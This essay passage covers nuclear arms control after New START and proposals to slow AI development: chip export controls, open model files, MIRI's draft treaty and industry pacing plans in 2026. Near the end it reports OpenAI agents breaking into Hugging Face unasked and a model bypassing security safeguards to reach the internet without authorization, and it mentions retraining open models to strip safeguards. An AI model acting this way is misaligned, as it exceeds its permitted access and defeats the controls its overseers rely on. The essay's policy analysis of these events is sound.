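Schelling preferred keeping some weapons partly because nuclear relations were calm in 2009. He saw no sign of an arms race among the established nuclear powers and expected Russia and the United States to make substantial cuts. The next year they signed New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers and gave each the right to inspect the other's bases.

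The inspections ended before the limits did. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, when the United States was helping Ukraine fight it. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, though both sides said they were still observing the limits.

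New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump didn't take up the offer. He called the treaty a bad deal and wanted a new one that included China. Russian officials replied that Britain and France should then be included too.

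China has refused. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to an Associated Press report in the Brandon Sun, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Fox News gives about 4,000 each for the United States and Russia, probably because it leaves out retired warheads. A freeze at present levels would keep China far behind, but an equal limit near China's level would require the other two to give up most of their weapons. China may also want to expand before negotiating, since experts expect it to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030.

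Russia and the United States agreed in February that they should start new arms control talks quickly. They hadn't done so by late September, when Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said the talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Any of them could sign such a declaration without giving up a weapon or admitting an inspector, so by Kydd's reasoning it should have done little to build trust. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and wouldn't force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented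 summit* (2026).

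## Chips, model files and know-how in artificial intelligence

Some researchers want the United States and China to limit artificial intelligence (AI) as well as warheads. They most fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Nobody has built it yet, so governments could still give it up before the breakthrough, as Joy recommended. But the systems that might lead to it already have hundreds of millions of users, and their developers are competing to improve them.

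A company trains a modern AI model by using specialized chips to process an enormous amount of text and other data. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's answers. The finished model is a file of these numbers. A government that wanted to stop people from training more powerful models could try to control the chips, the methods or the people who know how to train them. It might also have to deal with the model files that already exist.

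### One maker of the essential machine

Chips are the easiest of these to control. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, and only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. Those factories rely on one Dutch company, ASML, whose machines cost around $250 million each and print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the light in older deep ultraviolet machines. The shorter wavelength lets EUV machines print finer patterns in fewer steps.

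In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to keep EUV machines out of China, and ASML says it has never sold one there. But according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), a secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. Two people with knowledge of the project said former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines.

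China had offered semiconductor experts from abroad bonuses of at least $420,000 each, and some recruits worked under false names. Reuters' sources said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without these veterans. About 100 recent graduates were also taking components apart and reassembling them, while a camera at each desk recorded their work.

This fits Collins's finding that skill moves with people, and shows how hard it is to keep people from moving. ASML's employees sign confidentiality agreements, but the company has found them hard to enforce abroad. In 2019 it won $845 million from a former engineer accused of stealing its secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing.

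Besides the veterans' skill, the project had parts from older ASML machines, and everyone involved knew that an EUV machine could work. Still, hiring ASML's engineers didn't provide the skills of ASML's suppliers. The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips, largely because the team couldn't obtain optics as good as those that the German firm Zeiss supplies to ASML.

ASML built its first prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in 2001, but the technology didn't produce commercial chips until 2019. China's government wanted working chips from its own prototype by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the prototype still hadn't made any chips. It put Chinese production of lithography machines, which print circuits, at five a year, against ASML's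 130. An analyst at the bank UBS thought China was where ASML had been in 2004 and wouldn't have a practical EUV machine within a decade, according to the Vietnamese news report *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc* (Soha, 2026). A Huawei executive confirmed in October that China was developing an EUV machine but gave no date, according to the Russian article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

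The chokepoint will therefore probably last several more years, though it may matter less over time. Huawei is also trying to get more out of older machines by placing a chip's components closer together. The export controls have given China a strong reason to do both.

### Files that nobody can recall

Some companies keep their model files on their own servers and let customers use them over the internet. Others release "open" models, which anyone can download. People can copy a model file as easily as a film, so it can spread without having to copy itself like the robots Joy feared. Once thousands of people have a copy, the developer can't get it back, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

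Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. In 2025, OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120B, and said it could run on a single high-end chip. Controls on large data centres wouldn't stop people from using it.

Keeping the best models closed delays the spread of their abilities for a while. The research organization Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, many of them open, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Both figures come from tests, which may miss weaknesses that show up in ordinary use. Still, the figures suggest that an ability now available only from a closed model will probably be in a downloadable file within a year.

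The methods are partly public too. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. Companies now keep more of their methods secret, and their staff have learned by practice which experiments to run and how to keep a large training run from failing. It is hard to say how much of this skill could be written down. The short lag before other laboratories catch up suggests that they can acquire or replace it quickly.

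Some of the skill of making AI may also be built into AI models, so that people can use it without learning it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building its successors. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, so he has seen this work up close but has a commercial interest in how people judge it. If he is right, an open model that could do good AI research would give its users some of the know-how of a laboratory's staff. As in the trial with novices in biology, the help might prove less useful in practice than in tests.

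### A draft treaty

The most detailed plan for stopping this work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that has long warned about superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations, and it measures computing power in H100s, a type of chip made by Nvidia. The main terms are:

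- Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and give inspectors physical access to them.
- Nobody may do research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.
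- Members restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside the treaty. They impose sanctions on anyone working towards superintelligence and can move on to other ways of disrupting the work.

The treaty would let people keep using existing models and developing specialized AI, such as software for self-driving cars. Its limit on training computation is low by present standards. Gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Both exceed the limit, so anyone could still download models that companies would not be allowed to train.

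This only works if governments act before someone trains a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model could do catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to control how people use chips as well as how they train models. That would require more invasive inspections.

### Why limits on chips weaken

A fixed limit on computing allows more capable models each year, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train them. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the same result would take 1/243 as much computing after five years.

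Suppose somebody has the 16 H100s that the treaty lets anyone keep, and that each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁴ operations would take 10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years. After five years of improvements in training methods, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about three days.

Estimates of this improvement vary a lot. The threefold figure is based on Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the computing needed for language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found a halving time of 16 months for image recognition. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the yearly improvement had reached about fourfold. The table applies each rate to the 16 chips.

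| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Improvement over five years | Time to match the two-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 times | 13 times | 54 days |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 20 times | 37 days |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8 times | 181 times | 4 days |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 243 times | 3 days |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 1,024 times | 17 hours |
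| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 4,096 times | 4 hours |

The fastest estimate implies about 300 times as much improvement over five years as the slowest. All of these estimates depend on progress continuing at the same rate under a treaty, which is doubtful. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested many of the improvements from the same period on small models and could account for less than a hundredfold gain, compared with the roughly 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho's figures. They concluded that the most important improvements save much more computing in large training runs than in small ones. If so, a treaty that kept training runs small would also deny developers much of the benefit of better methods.

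However, a single discovery can reduce the computing needed faster than the trend. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress at once. Inspectors would have little warning of another such discovery. AI that does research could also speed up this progress overall.

Nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take, and these figures don't show it. But even at the slower rates, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues say that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible. They propose restricting research so that such monitoring isn't needed.

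A research ban is much closer to Joy's request that people stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. MIRI's plan would enforce the ban through interviews, whistle-blowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods, since a new method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skill to contribute to AI research. That is far fewer than the number who could brew beer in 1920, but many more than the 50 to 80 good bomb designers in the United States. These AI researchers work for many companies in several countries, and useful AI research is hard to tell from dangerous research.

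### Can governments stop it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, who leads it, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the book's website, sets out their answer to people who think a ban is impossible. They write that governments already hold back many technologies. Private companies can't enrich uranium without oversight, however useful cheap energy would be, and American regulators have slowed new drugs, housing and nuclear power.

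They think governments often overdo this, and would welcome faster progress in medicine and energy. They argue that a ban on advanced AI wouldn't affect most people, since few have dozens of top AI chips at home and everyone could keep today's chatbots. They also suggest building kill switches into AI chips, but say this wouldn't be enough by itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares's examples show that governments can slow down law-abiding companies, but they are weaker evidence that one government can stop another. The United States held back its own nuclear power industry while China built reactors, and nine countries acquired nuclear weapons despite controls on uranium. Yudkowsky and Soares expect some countries to reject a ban and say that a treaty would need real monitoring and enforcement. But they argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that leaders who expected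 to die along with their children would sincerely keep a treaty and help enforce it.

Whether a government would give up superintelligence depends heavily on how likely its leaders think disaster is. Suppose it values a world without superintelligence at 4, the same as when everyone disarms in the assurance game. It values being the only country with superintelligence at 5, and extinction at 0. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is *q*, building it first is worth 5(1 − *q*), which is more than 4 when *q* is below 20 per cent. A government that put the risk at 10 per cent would still want to build it. One that was certain of extinction would have no reason to build it whatever its rivals did, much as Nixon saw little reason to keep biological weapons.

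Trust matters most when a government's estimate of the risk falls between those two beliefs. A government that put the risk at 40 per cent would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, but holding back might not make it any safer if it expected a rival to go ahead. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent risk of extinction should be enough to persuade governments to stop. That risk would not be enough with the values above, but it would be if winning were worth only 4.2.

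Critics of the book doubt that the risk is close to certain. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls near-certainty an extraordinary claim and says it rests on thought experiments and unexamined premises. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, likewise finds that the argument depends on unresolved questions. If leaders agree with the critics, the prediction that they would sincerely keep a treaty also fails.

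Another objection is that a ban would require too much surveillance. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work, according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*. Earlier that year, OpenAI had written in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that stopping the development of AI generally smarter than humans forever was neither possible nor desirable. The surveillance objection is overstated while dangerous training needs thousands of chips, because inspectors can watch data centres instead of people. It becomes more serious as better methods reduce the number of chips needed.

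MIRI's treaty would also leave the chips in place, so a country that broke it could start a large training run quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments closed the chip factories and scrapped existing chips, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity for such a run. They accepted the shorter delay so that people could keep the benefits of present AI, and they hope close monitoring will make up for it. They admit that governments don't yet have the political will for either version.

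### Companies that slowed down alone

Without a treaty, a company that stops may fall behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge in response to this problem, and under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. Merkle had similarly argued that responsible people who stop working on nanotechnology just leave the work to others.

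Events that summer increased the pressure to slow down. In July, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" urged the industry to do so together. The same month, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August.

In September Amodei called for slower progress across the industry. Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

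1. Each company gives outside evaluators almost the same access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step is the closest of the three to an inspection, and the other two would be hard to trust without it.

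OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Later in September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that supported outside checks but set no limit on the pace of progress.

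OpenAI paused again that month, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models because one of its models had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. The company later said that this had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

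The pauses are evidence against the claim that nobody will slow down first. But OpenAI was responding to failures of its own systems, and those failures might have done the company more harm if it had carried on. ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown.

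### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said no security incident had prompted the delay. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company wanted more time to improve the model's security and alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend.

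Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, calls this a small first step towards a speed limit on self-improving AI.

Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tried to work out how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports these median estimates from the group's model:

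| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants in law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay in training would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small presumably because Anthropic will keep doing research during the delay. All these figures are very uncertain because they depend on a model of a process that nobody has yet observed from start to finish.

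Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about whether anyone should stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that developers can make the risks very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts the last point more than he argues for it.

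Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower work, far longer than the American lead over China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume work as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would be a costly signal of the kind Kydd describes, and it would put part of the American lead at risk. China might take it as a sign of trustworthiness, or might just use the time to catch up.

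OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's. The proposal would limit how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, and raise those limits as safety methods improved. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each level of capability. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards would keep cautious companies from losing out to others.

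OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. But laboratories calculate it in different ways, and it misses some gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI didn't say who would check that companies kept to the limits, or what would happen to those that didn't. Amodei wants a law under which government agencies could block unsafe models, including those that companies use only internally.

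Companies may need a law to slow down together. If competitors agree among themselves to produce less, a court might treat them as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to the Ukrainian news site UA.News.
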